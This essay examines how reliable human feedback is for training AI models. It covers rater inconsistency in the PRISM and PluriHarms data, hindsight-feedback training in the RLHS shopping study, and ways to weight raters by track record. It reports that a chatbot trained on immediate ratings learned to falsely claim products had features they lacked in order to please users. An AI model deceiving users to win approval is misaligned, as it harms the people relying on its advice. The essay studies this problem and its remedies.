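The case for deferring to users on values assumes that they have settled preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that raters often don't. In a 1964 study, people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers on several issues. Other research suggests that people often form a preference when asked for one, using whatever comes to mind. They choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

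The researchers looked for the same instability in two datasets where people scored AI answers or requests on a 100-point scale. In the first, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

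In the second, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request was, and the corresponding figure was 36%. But this comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the two requests differed in meaning, so people had good reason to rate them differently. For the three pairs whose requests meant the same thing, about 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

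Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 pairs from PRISM in which an identical request and answer received inconsistent ratings. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. These proportions apply only to pairs chosen for being inconsistent, and they depend on how the researchers read the content. Someone who rates a greeting at 10 and later at 100 may just be bored. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

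Such errors may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

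If the woman with the cold has no settled view on how blunt a correction should be, a rater who picks the gentler one isn't overruling her. Her wish to be well by Friday is probably much more stable, and it is enough to justify correcting her. But unstable user preferences are no reason to prefer substitutes in general, since raters make up preferences too. They are also a problem for full-information accounts, because if a person's choice changes with the wording of the same facts, what she would want when informed depends partly on who informs her and how.

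A developer can check whether raters' judgments are stable by repeating some comparisons weeks later, rewording others and reversing their order. Doing this for a small sample is fairly cheap. It won't reveal differences in standards between raters who each apply their own consistently, as the three psychiatrists seem to have done.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

Another remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the rater knows what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. In the shopping version, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three products has it. The shopper asks questions, then buys one product or none.

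The researchers scored the result independently of anyone's satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price at which the shopper could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,000 therefore scores 0.67.

For training, a larger language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations, either as soon as the advice ended or after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning on the immediate judgments, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the result for the shopper fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they trained it on the later judgments, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but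 the result for the shopper rose to 0.18.

They then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| Result with human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
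|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a thumbs-up at that point would hardly have distinguished them. Their later ratings of the two differed clearly. The purchases were imaginary and the researchers assigned the requirements, so the size of the difference may not carry over to people spending their own money.

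Hindsight training works by changing whose expectations determine the reward. An immediate rating depends on what the user believes after reading the answer, which the chatbot can influence. In hindsight training, a separate model simulates what happens next without being influenced by the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the user too optimistic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being well by Friday is worth 1 to the woman with the cold, that the tablets' side effects subtract 0.2 on average, and that 60% of such colds are over by Friday regardless of treatment. Answer A leads her to expect a 90% chance of recovery and no side effects, while B gives her the true 60%.

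| | Value she expects when reading | Average value in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| A (agrees, and she takes the tablets) | 0.90 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| B (corrects her, and she doesn't) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The user would rate answer A higher immediately but answer B higher in hindsight. In real life she sees the outcome of only one answer, so she can't compare the two. A simulation can show a rater both outcomes side by side. A developer can get similar information from real users by randomly assigning them different answers and comparing how the groups fare.

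The accuracy of simulated hindsight depends on the model that runs the simulation. If that model predicts that antibiotics will cure a cold, hindsight feedback will reward the wrong answer with more confidence than before. In the shopping experiment, simulating with the small chatbot's own base model instead of the larger one lowered the average result from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far better than immediate feedback. But the course of an illness is much harder to simulate than whether a television has 8K resolution.

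The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two answers is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst results possible in a step. If γ is 0.9 and results range from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. This covers only consequences for the user. Unnecessary antibiotics also encourage resistant bacteria, which may harm somebody else years later, and no amount of hindsight about her own cold will show that.

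There is a little evidence that the training affects sycophancy beyond shopping, though the differences are small. One test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, with lower scores being better. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

### Asking users later

A developer could instead ask real users later whether they endorse a correction. This suits questions of tone and risk, where the user may be the best authority and the outcome alone doesn't show who was right. A user annoyed by a warning on Monday may be glad of it by the weekend, or may still find it condescending.

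Participants in the shopping study could give an informed second rating because the researchers told them whether the product was suitable. Most users of an assistant are never told this, so the follow-up question would have to include the relevant fact, such as that antibiotics don't work on colds. The developer would then choose both the fact and its wording, and the user might agree out of politeness.

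Survey results also depend on who replies. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 users receive a correction, and 150 later endorse it while 50 still resent it. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second answer the survey, the developer hears from 15 people who endorse the correction and 20 who don't. The measured endorsement is 43%, although the true figure is 75%. Better follow-up costs money and requires the company to keep records of health questions that users may want deleted.

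A user may also endorse an answer later because a persuasive assistant changed her beliefs. The developer could test for this by randomly giving some users answer A and others answer B, then later asking both groups which answer they would rather have received. If each group chooses the answer it received, the endorsements show only that people got used to their answers. If people who received A also choose B once they know the facts, that is much better evidence that B served users well.

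### Scoring raters against verified outcomes

For factual questions, a developer can apply Goldman's advice about track records to its own raters. It includes comparisons whose right answers it has established independently, through laboratory tests, court records or running a program, and counts how often each rater is right. Developers commonly test raters on examples their staff have labeled instead, a practice Coyne regards as a sign of the extension role. Raters who agree with the staff may share their mistakes, which independently established answers can reveal.

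The scores can then determine how much each rater counts. If raters make mistakes independently and each is right with probability p on a question with two options, the best weight for a rater's vote is

ln(p/(1 − p))

A physician who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and a labeler who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4. The physician therefore narrowly outweighs five such labelers who all disagree with her. When raters share misconceptions, their errors aren't independent, and the formula gives them too much combined weight.

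Measuring a rater's accuracy reliably takes many test questions. A rater who gets 80 of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 72% and 88%. Telling an 80% rater from an 85% one with reasonable confidence takes around 900 questions each, which is expensive when the raters are physicians. AI judges can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but they may have seen published answers in training, so a developer would need to test them on new cases.

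Questions with verified answers also tend to be the ones that are easier to verify, and a judge's skill on them may not carry over to other questions. A physician who reliably spots dangerous drug interactions might still miss that an answer has endorsed a user's doubtful story about her sister. The developer might check advice about a quarrel by waiting to see whether the sisters reconcile, but this depends on the sister as much as on the answer, and reconciling is not always the better outcome.
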